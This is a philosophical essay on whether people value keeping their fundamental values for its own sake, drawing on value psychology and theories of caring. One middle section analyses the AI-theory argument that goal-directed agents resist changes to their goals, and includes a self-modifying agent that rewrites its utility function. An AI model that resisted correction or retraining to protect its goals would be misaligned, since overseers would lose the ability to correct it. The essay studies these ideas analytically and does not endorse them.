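# Do people value keeping their fundamental values for its own sake?

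## What it means to value keeping one's own values

If a drug would end a woman's concern for honesty, she could object that she would tell more lies, which she thinks is bad. If she also values keeping her deepest values for its own sake, she would see no longer caring about honesty as a loss even if she happened never to lie again. The first objection is easy to understand, but it is much less clear whether people generally have the second, though many assume that they and nearly everyone else do.

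Value preservation means continuing to hold the fundamental values one holds now. The assumption that people care about it for its own sake is a claim about human psychology, so evidence can count for or against it. If the assumption is true, a person loses something when her values change, even if everything else she cares about fares as well as before. If people care about value preservation only as a means, the objection to changing their values could be fully met by securing what those values promote, such as honesty or the welfare of others, in some other way. A philosopher who starts from the assumption is therefore relying on a psychological claim that psychologists may not have established.

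Casual observation doesn't obviously favour it either. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper mainly about artificial agents, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) remarks that humans "often seem happy to let our final goals and values drift". He suggests that this may often be because people do not know precisely what their final goals are. He offers no data for this impression, but the opposite view is usually only an impression too.

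### What counts as a change of values

A fundamental value is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to judge other things. Honesty and the welfare of others are typical examples. Social scientists have long treated values as standards of judgement. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* places his theory in a tradition that treats values as the criteria people use to evaluate actions, people and events. A value change is a change in what a person cares about for its own sake, which excludes much of what people call a change of values.

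Sometimes a person acts differently only because they have learned a new fact. A man who cares about animals stops buying a brand of eggs after he finds out how the hens live. His shopping and one of his beliefs have changed, but he cares about animals as he did before.

Sometimes the person has chosen a new means to the same end. In the talk *Intrinsic Values*, Greenberg (2018) describes someone who decides to become a tenured professor in order to understand the world more deeply. Studying in their free time might give them most of what they want for far less effort. If they give up on becoming a professor for that reason, they still want to understand the world just as much. Bostrom expects any intelligent agent to revise its subgoals in this way as it learns more.

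Discovering what one valued all along is the hardest case to distinguish from a real change in values. Greenberg, for example, came to think after reading philosophy that his values, apart from those concerning himself and the people close to him, were all about the happiness and suffering of conscious beings. He later decided that he had misread his own mind, and that he also cared about people believing true things and about not doing great harm while trying to help. If he is right, only his beliefs about his values changed. But he also thinks that reflection does change people's values, and it is difficult to see how he or an observer could be sure which had happened.

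By contrast, Bostrom counts the following case as a change in the values themselves. Someone decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake, although at the time they have no particular feeling for their future child and may not even like children. Neither a fact they could learn beforehand nor a better plan explains the change in what they value.

A person's willingness to learn, change plans or understand themselves better is not evidence that they don't care about keeping their values. A survey respondent who reports that her values have changed a great deal since she was twenty may be thinking of any of these.

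### Valuing something for its own sake

People value something instrumentally if they value it only as a means to something else, and intrinsically if they value it for its own sake and would still value it without its useful effects. You can test whether you value something intrinsically by listing what it does for you, imagining all of that removed, and seeing whether you still care about it.

Money is the standard example of something people value for what it gets them. It buys food and cars, and through them nourishment, pleasure and independence. Greenberg asks his audience to imagine hyperinflation so severe that money buys nothing. He expects most people would then regard the notes as just paper. By contrast, you want a very enjoyable experience for itself, so you would be puzzled if someone objected that you got nothing out of it.

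According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), G. E. Moore suggested an earlier version of this test when he proposed asking which things we would judge good if they existed "in absolute isolation". Moore wanted to know what is good, whereas the question about value preservation is what people in fact value, and the answers can differ. Greenberg stresses that deciding on the one true value does not make a person's brain start valuing only that. Similarly, somebody might conclude that keeping her present values is pointless and still want to keep them.

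The test can mislead in both directions. Greenberg's example of a false positive involves a heap of gold coins. You remember to rule out using them to buy a pirate ship or rule a kingdom, but you still vaguely assume that you could melt them into a statue of yourself. You conclude that you value the gold for its own sake, when you value the statue. The same mistake is easy to make when testing whether people value keeping their values. The honest woman may try to imagine losing her concern for honesty with no bad effects, and still half picture herself deceiving her friends.

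The false negative comes from a subtler point about the word "intrinsic". Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, a paper first published in 1983, argues that philosophers often treat two distinctions as one. The first is between valuing something for its own sake, as an end, and valuing it for the sake of something else, as a means. The second is between the value a thing has in itself and the value it gets from outside. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) gives the example of a memento, which people may treasure as an end, but precisely because of its connection with someone they care about. Keeping one's values would be similar. The honest woman would preserve a concern that is already hers, and its being hers is a relation, so she could value keeping it for its own sake even if nothing in the concern taken alone explains why. The Stanford Encyclopedia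 of Philosophy nevertheless defends the traditional use of "intrinsic" for whatever has value for its own sake, which is the sense needed here.

Korsgaard also holds that people value some things, such as luxurious instruments, for their own sakes but only on condition that they are useful. Her example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. Its owner may lose interest in it if it can't be used for cooking, even though she valued it as more than a tool while it was in use. Somebody might likewise value remaining honest for its own sake, provided that honesty does some good in the world. A test that imagines away all the effects of her honesty would then wrongly suggest that she cared only about those effects. An attachment that survives the test is therefore fairly good evidence of intrinsic valuing, unless the case is like that of the gold statue. If the attachment does not survive, the person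 may still value the thing for its own sake, on condition that it has certain effects.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that we want to keep our values may mean any of these:

- People resist changes to their fundamental values.
- They resist because keeping a value helps to realise it. (Bostrom calls an agent's instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals goal-content integrity.)
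- Valuing something already includes wanting to go on valuing it, so that a person without this wish would not fully value the thing.
- People value the preservation of their values for its own sake.

Knowing that people resist, or would resist, changes to their values doesn't establish their motive. The claim that valuing something includes wanting to go on valuing it is about what valuing is, so a survey alone is unlikely to settle it.

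People can resist a change to their values without valuing the preservation of those values for its own sake. Suppose a woman runs a shelter for homeless people and cares about them deeply. A company offers her a large fee to test a drug that would make her indifferent to them, and she refuses because the shelter would close. She then learns that an equally devoted and more capable successor is ready to take over, and that the residents will be at least as well off. After thinking about it, she no longer minds taking the drug. Her earlier refusal was sincere, but it was for the residents' sake. (Those who think that caring includes wanting to go on caring must say either that her care was incomplete or that she is still somewhat reluctant.) If she had still refused, that would not show that she valued keeping her values for its own sake, since she might believe that her value is the right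 one to have, or simply dislike being altered.

Conversely, a person might value keeping her values for its own sake and still give one up because something else mattered more. An intrinsic concern with one's own values can also favour changing them. Bostrom allows that an agent might have a final goal of becoming the type of agent that is motivated by compassion. This goal is a second-order attitude, an attitude towards one's own attitudes, and it gives someone who is not yet compassionate a reason to change. He suggests that some would-be parents may have such a goal, and that part of what they want for its own sake is to become a person who cares about another individual for that individual's own sake.

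One survey came close to asking people directly whether they value keeping their values. Clearer Thinking (2018), a website of free reasoning tools that Greenberg founded, showed respondents 60 possible intrinsic values. For each, they said whether they did not value it, valued it but not intrinsically, or would value it even if it brought no other benefit. One item was "That my values do not change to something different than they are right now". Among the 60, it had the sixth strongest association with being conservative, after controlling for age, gender and identification with effective altruism. This ranking reflects a difference between conservatives and liberals, not how many people in either group hold the value. A related item, "That I continue to care about other people", was among those most associated with being a woman and with not being an effective altruist. But it covers only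 one particular value, and a person could choose it because she thinks caring for others is good, even if she doesn't care about keeping her own values for their own sake.

Greenberg tried to make sure that people understood the question, removing about 30 per cent of the data because respondents failed a short quiz or could not give a suitable definition of intrinsic value. The remaining 215 respondents were far from typical, since they came from an online labour market and Facebook, and 147 of them identified at least partly with effective altruism. Clearer Thinking also warns that people find it very hard to judge their own intrinsic values and that the ratings are not a definitive measure. So far, the item shows that people can be asked the question and that at least some respondents answered yes.

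### How psychologists measure values

Most psychological research on values uses a different kind of question. Schwartz's theory distinguishes ten broad values, including benevolence, security, achievement and self-direction, and arranges them in a circle with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite. *Personality Traits and Personal Values* (Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi) describes the two main questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 56 or 57 items as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read 40 short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them. One description begins "It is important to her to live in secure surroundings."

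How a person ranks their values matters more than the raw scores, because most people approve of most of the values on the list and choose between them according to which they rank higher. Some respondents also rate everything highly. Researchers therefore often adjust for each respondent's average rating. *Is Person-Group Value Congruence Always a Good Thing?*, a study of Polish teenagers, does this with a longer version that has 57 portraits. A score below zero there means that a value is less important to someone than their other values are on average. If someone's benevolence score falls, they may care less about others, or they may care as much as before while another value has become more important to them.

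These instruments are good for finding out what people consider important now. They were not designed to separate ends from means, since a guiding principle can be either, and a high rating does not show whether the respondent wants to keep rating the value highly. Schwartz's "conservation" values, which cover tradition, conformity and security, are also different from an interest in preserving one's own values. Someone who scores high on tradition wants to maintain her group's customs, but she may hardly have thought about whether she will still want that in twenty years.

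Many of the studies that come nearest to the question measure traits rather than values. A trait is a lasting tendency in how a person thinks, feels or acts. According to Parks-Leduc and colleagues, traits describe people and values motivate them. A creative person does creative things, but someone can think creativity important and want to be creative without ever producing anything. The same researchers pooled 60 studies to see how closely traits and values are related. The correlation was 0.61 between agreeableness and benevolence and 0.52 between openness to experience and self-direction, where 1 would be a perfect match. Those were among the strongest correlations, and most were much weaker. Even a correlation of 0.61 leaves more than half of the variation in one unaccounted for by the other. The figures may also overstate the resemblance, because some of the portraits used to measure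 values contain a sentence that describes behaviour. The security portrait, for instance, continues "She avoids anything that might endanger her safety."

Traits and values also seem to last in different ways. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, measured the values of 2,875 Australian adults, and the traits of most of them, twice, two years apart. The more important a value was to someone, the more stable it tended to be. Strong traits were about as stable as weak ones, and traits at the extremes were often slightly less stable. A value can persist without anybody wanting it to, so this difference does not by itself show that people guard what matters most to them. McAdams, Trzesniewski and colleagues (2021), in *Self and Identity in Personality Psychology*, describe a general tendency to seek feedback that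 confirms one's existing view of oneself, which would favour stability even in a person who had never considered whether to keep her values.

The difference limits what we can learn from research on personality change. A person who wants to be calmer or more outgoing wants to feel and behave differently, often for the sake of things she already cares about. She may still be unwilling to care about different things.

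## The instrumental argument for keeping one's goals

A person who cares about something has an obvious reason to keep caring about it, because if she stopped, she would no longer do anything for it. Writers on artificial intelligence have generalized this argument. Most of them have machines in mind, but they intend it to cover any agent with goals, including people. If the argument works, it can explain a good deal of resistance to value change without assuming that anyone values keeping their values for its own sake.

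### The premises

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He thinks almost all such systems would protect their utility functions, which they use to rank outcomes, from modification.

Omohundro gives his reasons in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper. A system that can rewrite its own software makes choices that affect its whole future. If it finds a faster algorithm, it performs better from then on. If it makes a change that subtly alters its goals, it may behave badly from then on, by its present standards. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and then, through a mutation or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, acquires the goal of burning them. The agent would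 then work against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it.

Bostrom states the argument in a form that has nothing to do with software. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal, something it pursues for its own sake, and this goal concerns the future.
2. What the agent does later will affect whether the goal is achieved.
3. The agent will later act on whatever final goals it has then, so it is more likely to act for its present goal if it still has it.
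4. The agent has an instrumental reason to do what makes its present goal more likely to be achieved.

The agent therefore has an instrumental reason, now, to prevent changes to its final goals.

The first premise is true of most things people care about deeply, but not of everything they want. Wanting to finish this afternoon's marathon, for example, gives a man no reason to mind what he wants next week. The second premise fails when other people will do the job as well. The third usually holds, but someone may go on serving an old goal out of habit or because she promised to. Whether the fourth holds depends on what it takes to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of this. If promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, we have to say what it is more likely than,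 which depends on what would happen if the agent did change.

None of the premises involves a wish to keep one's goals for its own sake. Bostrom makes a similar point about survival. He thinks that people usually place some final value on staying alive, but that an agent that placed none on it would still often have reason to survive so that it could keep working toward its goals. He considers keeping one's goals in a sense even more fundamental than surviving, since an agent that can copy itself exactly doesn't need any particular copy to last. Among humans, survival may seem more fundamental, which he attributes to its usually being one of our final goals. He doesn't suggest that keeping our goals is usually one too.

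### Gandhi and the pill

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, illustrates the argument with a human example. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can see that he would kill some of them if he took the pill.

Most readers find this convincing, and the instrumental argument explains it well. Gandhi's concern for his future victims is enough to make him refuse, even if he has no attachment to his own character. But the case is unusually favourable, because he would have several other reasons to refuse. Suppose he knew that after taking the pill he would spend the rest of his life somewhere he could harm nobody, and that others would carry on all his work. He would then have no instrumental reason to refuse, but many people would probably still expect him to. He might believe that it is wicked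 even to want to kill, be horrified at the thought of a drug rearranging his mind, or value remaining the sort of man he is. We can't tell from the original story which of these reasons matter.

The instrumental argument is supposed to work for any final goal, so it should also apply to someone who, unlike Gandhi, has no moral convictions. Suppose a complete egoist wants only to be rich, and is offered a pill that would make him generous. He refuses because he would give his money away, even though he doesn't think greed is right and may not be proud of it. If he instead wanted only his own pleasure, and learned that generous people enjoy life more, he would have an instrumental reason to take the pill. The strength of the instrumental reason, and even whether it favors keeping or changing one's goals, depends on what the agent wants.

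The story is also evidence of how readers expect Gandhi to behave rather than of how people behave. Few people will ever have to consider a change as drastic as going from pacifist to murderer.

### Judging by present values or by later ones

The fourth premise takes it for granted that an agent judges the future by its present goals. An agent could instead judge each moment by the goals it will have at that moment. Write s_t for the state of the world at time t, V_now for the agent's present values, V_t for the values it will have at time t, and E for the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The first kind of agent chooses whatever maximises

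E[sum of V_now(s_t)]

and the second kind chooses whatever maximises

E[sum of V_t(s_t)].

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved theorems about both kinds of agent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, the agent chooses at every step both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. Each utility function gives every moment a score between 0 and 1, and the weight of a score is multiplied by a constant γ, also between 0 and 1, with each step into the future. The agent can make any change to itself at any time, which the researchers acknowledge is an exaggeration.

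They call an agent "realistic" if it foresees that its later self will act on its new utility function, but judges the whole future by its current one. They prove that if such an agent starts by choosing optimally, it will never change itself in a way that makes its later choices worse by its original utility function.

A "hedonistic" agent scores each moment with the utility function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues show that if such an agent is free to pick its own utility function, it has a positive reason to change it, not merely no reason to resist a change. Its best option is a function that gives everything a score of 1. With a discount factor of γ, its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. If γ is 0.9, the total is 10, however badly things go in the world. An agent that can't choose its values so freely may still resist some changes, because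 if the only values on offer would be harder to satisfy than its present ones, it does better to refuse them.

Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing program that discovers a bug allowing it to reset its own utility function so that every situation counts as a complete success. The hedonistic version makes the change and stops trying to win at chess. The realistic version leaves its utility function alone, because its later self would win fewer games with the new one.

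They also describe an "ignorant" agent. Like the realistic agent, it judges by its present values, but it predicts the future as though its way of choosing would stay the same whatever it did to itself. It is therefore indifferent to changes and may make a disastrous one by accident. So an agent will reliably resist a change only if it foresees the effects and judges them by its present values. People often don't foresee the effects. A man who takes a job at a bank may never consider how ten years there will affect what he cares about. If he does change, we can't infer which values he would have used to judge the change if he had thought about it.

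The utility functions in the paper's model score only what happens in the world, not whether the agent has modified itself. This assumption matters more for the question about people than the theorems do. Everitt and colleagues note that a designer could add a penalty for self-modification, but that the realistic agent doesn't need one. An agent can therefore firmly refuse to change its values while attaching no value to keeping them, and the same could be true of a person.

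The realistic agent may also make or decline a harmless change, one that makes no difference to how well things go by its present standard. An earlier proof in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) ruled out such changes by requiring a strict improvement, on the ground that a change that gains nothing isn't worth the trouble. A person might likewise decline a harmless change just to avoid the trouble.

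### A donor and a trust

Suppose a woman gives $1,000 a year to a charity that treats blindness and plans to do so for 20 years. If her values changed after year 5 and she stopped giving, the charity would lose 15 payments, or $15,000, which is the cost of the change by her present values. If she thought this had a one in five chance of happening, the expected loss would be $3,000, and she would have reason to forgo up to that much giving to rule it out.

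The two ways of judging the future lead her to opposite choices. Suppose that by her present values, a year in which she gives is worth 0.5 and a year in which she doesn't is worth 0. By the values she might acquire, only sailing matters, and a year on her boat is worth 1. If she judges every year by her present values, with no discount for later years, keeping them is worth 20 × 0.5 = 10 and changing is worth only 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If she instead judges each year by the values she will have in that year, keeping her values is still worth 10, but changing is worth 2.5 + 15 = 17.5, so she would have reason to look forward to the change.

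Now suppose she judges by her present values and, before they can change, puts money in a trust that will make the remaining 15 payments whatever she comes to value. The charity then gets its 20,000 dollars whether or not her values change, and by her present values the future is worth 10 in both cases. She no longer has an instrumental reason to go on caring about blind people. If she is still reluctant to change, her reluctance needs another explanation, as Gandhi's would if he could do no harm.

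The reason falls to zero only if the trust replaces everything her concern would have achieved. Over 15 years she might have persuaded friends to give, or noticed that another charity did more good with the same money. If those things would have been worth another 4,000 dollars to the cause, she still has a reason of that size. Her new values might also turn her against the charity, as the book lover came to burn books, and the trust would not stop her from campaigning to close it. If she could revoke the trust, she might later take the money back.

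The loss can also be smaller than the sum of the missed payments. Suppose her later self would give the 15,000 dollars to an animal shelter instead, and she now considers a dollar to the shelter half as valuable as a dollar to her own charity. By her current values, the change then loses the equivalent of 7,500 dollars in donations to her charity. Someone who expects to exchange one worthwhile concern for another has much less instrumental reason to resist the change than someone who expects to become indifferent or hostile to her original cause.

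The example also takes her present values as fixed standards. She might instead regard them as her best guess so far about what is worth caring about, and expect to know better in ten years. A strictly realistic agent cannot easily take this attitude. Everitt and colleagues point out that if an agent's utility function changes as it learns, but it judges by its present one, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn, which they regard as a drawback. A donor who wants to keep thinking about what matters reasons differently from their realistic agent, and she may not object to a change in her values that she expects to result from thinking well.

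### When changing a goal makes sense

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. An agent may save resources by deleting part of a complicated utility function that it will almost certainly never use. It may also change its goals to please or spite people who have preferences about them. Omohundro credits another exception to Carl Shulman. If an agent adopts a desire to retaliate, even when doing so would harm it, and lets others see this, it may never have to retaliate because nobody will dare to attack it. Bostrom describes a friendlier version, in which an agent might adopt honouring its past commitments as a final goal, and let others verify this, to get bargains that they would never offer to someone they couldn't trust.

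In these cases, the agent still decides according to its present goals. Hibbard cites a similar conclusion by Jürgen Schmidhuber about the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of itself. The machine could rewrite its utility function only after proving that the change is useful according to the present function. The instrumental argument is therefore an argument for doing whatever one's present goals favour, which usually, but not always, means keeping them.

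Bostrom's exception for agents with preferences about their own goals works differently, because such an agent cares about what it values as well as what happens as a result. His example is of wanting to become compassionate, but an agent could just as directly want to remain compassionate, or to keep whatever values it has. It would then have a reason to resist change even after somebody had set up a trust. But that reason comes from an extra final goal, and the instrumental argument doesn't show that any agent has this goal.

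### Whether it is irrational to let a goal go

A more basic objection is that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), who make this objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons). The instrumental argument concerns means-rationality, but they argue that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

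Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal by the second day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first. She spends the first day painting and doesn't press the button. On the second day she leaves the wall half finished, but she no longer wants it to be blue, so she isn't neglecting the means to anything she wants. She doesn't seem to have been instrumentally irrational on either day.

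An obvious reply is that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because it is irrational to fail to take the necessary means to a goal one has. When she decided, she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew that it never would be unless she kept this goal, but she let the goal go.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself now of the means you will later need to achieve your goal. If Marian had thrown away her last tin of paint on the first day, then on the second day she would still have wanted the wall to be blue but had no way to paint it. They make an exception where the means is the goal itself. If she abandons the goal, the wall stays unfinished only while finishing it is not her goal, so she never fails to achieve a goal she still has.

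This answer gives too much weight to when the failure happens. On the first day, Marian wants a blue wall, not a record of achieving whatever she happens to want at the time. Suppose a father wants his children to be provided for after his death, but gambles away everything he meant to leave them. He will be dead when they go hungry, but he has clearly neglected the means to something he wants now. If the time of the failure doesn't excuse him, it is hard to see why it should excuse Marian.

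Southan and colleagues' argument is stronger for goals that people want to achieve only for as long as they have them. A woman learning the violin may see no point in being able to play if she loses interest, so she can let that goal lapse without neglecting anything. But most people who care about the welfare of others want others to do well even if they themselves stop caring, so they have an instrumental reason to go on caring.

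It may also be a mistake to look for a single moment at which Marian goes wrong. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone may be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment in it. A writer who keeps putting off her book until tomorrow may never do anything irrational on a particular day, but still be irrational over the ten years in which she fails to write it. Tenenbaum was not responding to the timing problem, but if he is right, Marian could be irrational over the two days even if she is not irrational at any moment in them.

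The question about human motives doesn't depend on who is right in this dispute. Southan and colleagues deny that an agent must preserve its goals to be instrumentally rational, but preserving them could still be useful even if they are right. The donor can see that a change in her values would cost the charity 15,000 dollars. She may want to avoid the change for that reason, whether or not it would be irrational to let it happen.

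In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent gets its intrinsic desires at random and uses decision theory to work out which choices would then tend to be instrumentally rational. He finds a bias towards preserving desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and towards choices that leave less to chance. The bias holds on average across the desires an agent might have, so particular desires, such as the pleasure-seeker's, can still give an agent reason to change. People also don't get their desires at random. Evolution and upbringing may have made human desires more or less favourable to preservation than the average set.

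### From agents in general to people

Bostrom's impression that people often let their values drift is slightly at odds with his own argument. But if he is right that people often don't know exactly what their final goals are, some of the apparent drift may only be a change in how they understand or present themselves. His argument doesn't imply that anyone would resist such a change.

Bostrom accepts that people also willingly change their values, as would-be parents do. A would-be parent might wish to become a person who cares about another individual. He suggests that she might also want certain experiences and a certain social role, and that getting them requires coming to value the child for its own sake. If she wants those experiences and that role, changing her values is a means to things she already wants, so the instrumental argument would favour it. (Some philosophers doubt that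 anyone can decide to become a parent on the basis of her present values.) Bostrom adds that people's goals can be inconsistent, and that some people may want to change a few of them to reduce the inconsistency. He offers these as possible explanations and doesn't claim to have tested them.

Other writers are more confident about people, but they disagree. Some writers on AI risk say that humans roughly judge the future by their present values, and give this as one reason to expect the same of the machines that humans build, but they cite no evidence about humans. Others treat humans as counterexamples, since a person can stop wanting something she once wanted for its own sake without seeming to make any mistake about means.

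Everyday life provides limited evidence for either side. Everitt and colleagues observe that humans can so far make only crude modifications to their own brains, so hardly anyone has had to make Gandhi's choice. Most changes in what people care about are probably slow and unplanned. When a woman fails to prevent a change she didn't foresee, we learn very little about whether she would have wanted to prevent it.

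Stubbornness about goals is not much better evidence that people value keeping their fundamental values for its own sake. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly review research showing that people become strongly attached to goals they have chosen, often to a degree that can seem irrational. They propose that this attachment saves mental effort, protects a goal from interference, and keeps people motivated when there is no immediate reward. But a chosen goal, such as finishing a degree, need not be a fundamental value, and a habit can be useful without its usefulness being the person's motive. A student may benefit from being stubborn without ever having thought about why she doesn't give up.

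People can have a good instrumental reason to do something without being moved by it. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" partly because it suggests an inner pull that people feel and sometimes resist. He points out that filing a tax return serves most of a person's goals, yet nobody would normally say that people have a drive to do it. Keeping one's values may be similar. If the argument is sound, nearly everyone has an instrumental reason to keep their values, but we need evidence about people to know how many act on that reason, or how many donors would still mind their values changing once the trust was in place.

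## Whether caring about something includes wanting to go on caring

Once the donor has set up her trust, blind people no longer need her to go on caring about them. Some philosophers would say that if she cares about them, she must still want to go on caring, because wanting that is part of caring about something. If they are right, everyone who has fundamental values wants to keep them, and we can know this without asking anybody, much as we know that every triangle has three sides.

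### Frankfurt on caring

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed the best-known version of this view. He begins with the fact that we want many things without caring about them. His example in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), two lectures he gave at Stanford, is an idle inclination to flick away a crumb. We may be willing to act on the inclination, but we wouldn't care if it went away. According to Philip Quinn's review of *The Reasons of Love* (2004), Frankfurt says in that book that he can want an ice cream just for the pleasure of eating it, although eating it isn't important to him.

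Frankfurt thinks a second-order attitude turns wanting into caring. When we care about something, we want to go on wanting it, "at least until the goal has been reached". We feel that we have lapsed if we neglect the desire, and we are disposed to revive it if it starts to fade. Frankfurt calls this a commitment to the desire. He distinguishes it from having a free will, which on his view requires only that the desire moving a person at the time is one she wants to be moved by. Someone could meet that requirement from moment to moment while her desires came and went at random.

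Frankfurt had already connected caring with the future in his essay *The importance of what we care about* (1982). He wrote that a desire need not last beyond the moment, but caring is "inherently prospective", a phrase that Rousse (2016) discusses in *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*. Somebody who cares about something has to think of himself as having a future. This doesn't show that he wants to keep his values, since he could expect to care about other things in that future. Frankfurt makes the stronger claim, that such a person wants to go on wanting, most plainly in the Stanford lectures.

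If we accept the stronger claim, a woman who cares about honesty also wants to still care about it later. Her wish has no natural end, because honesty isn't a goal that anyone reaches. Rousse makes a similar point with William Blattner's example of a teacher, who can achieve the goal of getting tenure but never finishes being a teacher. The first woman's wish may still be weak, and other wishes may outweigh it. It is also a wish about honesty in particular. She may have a similar wish about her friends' welfare, and about everything else she cares about, without ever wanting to keep her values as such.

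The example of the crumb supports this claim less than it seems to. It is plausible that we have no wish to go on wanting something if we don't care about it, but it doesn't follow that we have such a wish whenever we do care. The woman who ran the shelter looks like a counterexample. She was devoted to the residents and had turned down a large fee for their sake, yet she no longer minded losing her concern for them once they had a capable successor to look after them. Frankfurt could reply that she never fully cared. But if all she lacked was a wish to go on caring, he would only be explaining how he uses the word "care".

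Agnieszka Jaworska raises a different objection in *Caring and Internality* (2007). She argues that caring can't depend on reflecting about one's own motives, because young children and people with Alzheimer's disease are capable of caring. A three-year-old may care about his baby sister without having any attitude towards his caring. Frankfurt thinks that small children merely follow their strongest impulses, so he would probably deny that the boy cares in the relevant sense. He allows that higher-order attitudes need not be thoughtful or fully conscious, and he might find one in some of Jaworska's cases. But if a wish to go on caring can be that faint, it is hard to see how it differs from simply caring.

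### Lewis on valuing

David Lewis gave a shorter answer in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), where he argued that to value something is to desire to desire it. His main aim was to define values, roughly as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. To avoid circularity, he could not then define valuing a thing as believing it valuable. Michael Smith's paper of the same title (1989) explains that theorists of this kind want valuing to be some sort of desire because that builds in a connection between believing that an act is right and wanting to do it.

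Lewis's formula seems to have the desired result, because anyone who values honesty automatically wants to have a desire for it. But it matters when she wants to have the desire. Write D_t(x) for desiring x at time t. On the most natural reading, somebody who values x now has the attitude

D_now(D_now(x)),

whereas somebody who wants to keep the value has the attitude

D_now(D_later(x)).

Valuing something now does not entail wanting to value it later, or vice versa. A student of twenty may want to long for adventure, and also hope that by forty she will long for something quieter. By Lewis's definition, she values adventure now, but she wants not to value it later. Augustine, who recalled praying for chastity "but not yet", seems to have been in the opposite position. He wanted to desire chastity eventually, but was not keen to desire it at the time.

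People rarely attach dates to such wishes. A woman who wants to be moved by honesty doesn't usually mean just this week. But if she has never considered how she wants to be in ten years, we shouldn't credit her with a wish about it merely because she didn't rule those years out. We could define valuing something as desiring to desire it from now on, but then the student wouldn't count as valuing adventure at all, even if she organised her whole life around it.

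### Scheffler on valuing

Samuel Scheffler's essay "Valuing" (2010) distinguishes valuing something from wanting it and from wanting to want it. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, lists the four conditions Scheffler thinks are necessary for valuing something non-instrumentally, and illustrates them with an opera lover. She believes opera is worthwhile. She is prone to emotions about it, such as ecstasy at the end of a performance or disappointment when one is cancelled. She feels these emotions are merited. She also tends to treat facts about opera as reasons for action; for example, she treats a new production as a reason to keep an evening free.

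None of the four conditions concerns what she will value later or her attitude towards valuing opera now. She can meet all four and be calm about the possibility that she will no longer care about opera in ten years. She may instead dread this, but on Scheffler's account the dread would be additional to valuing opera, not part of it.

In special cases, the fourth condition can lead someone to want to go on valuing something. In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, Scheffler says that valuing a relationship with someone partly consists of being disposed to treat that person's needs and interests as reasons that one would not otherwise have. If your friend needs you to care about her next year as well, you have a reason to go on caring, and if you value the friendship, you will be disposed to see it. This reason comes from your friend's needs, and an opera house has no comparable need for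 one particular enthusiast.

Kubala argues that Scheffler demands too much, because people can value things they don't believe to be valuable. He describes a fan of a trashy television show who watches it regularly, would be upset if the network cancelled it, and thinks this reaction would be fitting, although he can't name anything good about the show. The fan doesn't value it just as a way to relax, since other shows might relax him more and he doesn't care about those. Kubala doesn't ask whether the fan would mind losing interest in the show. Many fans would hate to lose a show while they still loved it, but wouldn't be troubled to learn that they will be bored with it by spring. A television show is hardly a fundamental value, but the example helps distinguish minding the loss of something you value from minding that you will stop valuing it.

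### People who want to stop

Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug and hates the craving. Frankfurt, Lewis and Scheffler can all agree that this craving is a desire and not a value. For Frankfurt, a desire that someone disowns gives him a problem but no reason to act, however powerful it is. On Lewis's account, the addict doesn't desire to desire the drug. On Scheffler's, he doesn't believe that the drug is good or that his excitement about it is merited. His wish to be rid of the craving therefore isn't evidence about whether people want to keep their values.

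Someone who wants to fall out of love poses a more serious difficulty for Frankfurt. Suppose a woman loves a man who treats her badly, and she wishes she could stop. If she only wants to lose a longing for his company, this is another case of an unwelcome desire. But suppose his welfare also matters to her for its own sake, she arranges her life around it, and she wants this to end. Frankfurt distinguishes this kind of love from infatuation and dependency, and regards it as a form of caring. According to Quinn, he accepts that it can seriously harm the person who loves, and that people sometimes love what they do not want to love. Since he also thinks that caring includes wanting to go on caring, he seems committed to saying that the woman wants both to go on loving the man and to stop.

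He describes such people as divided, and many of them probably are. Someone may throw away a former lover's letters and then go through the bin for them. But it seems possible for a woman to love a man and wholeheartedly wish that she didn't. If it is, caring about someone doesn't include wanting to go on caring. Lewis would have to group her with the addict, as somebody who desires the man's good without valuing it. That is awkward too, because she has built so much of her life around him. T. M. Scanlon mentions the possibility that a desire is truly part of a person because of its role in her life, whether or not she holds it freely. By that standard, her concern for him is hers in a way that the addict's craving may not be.

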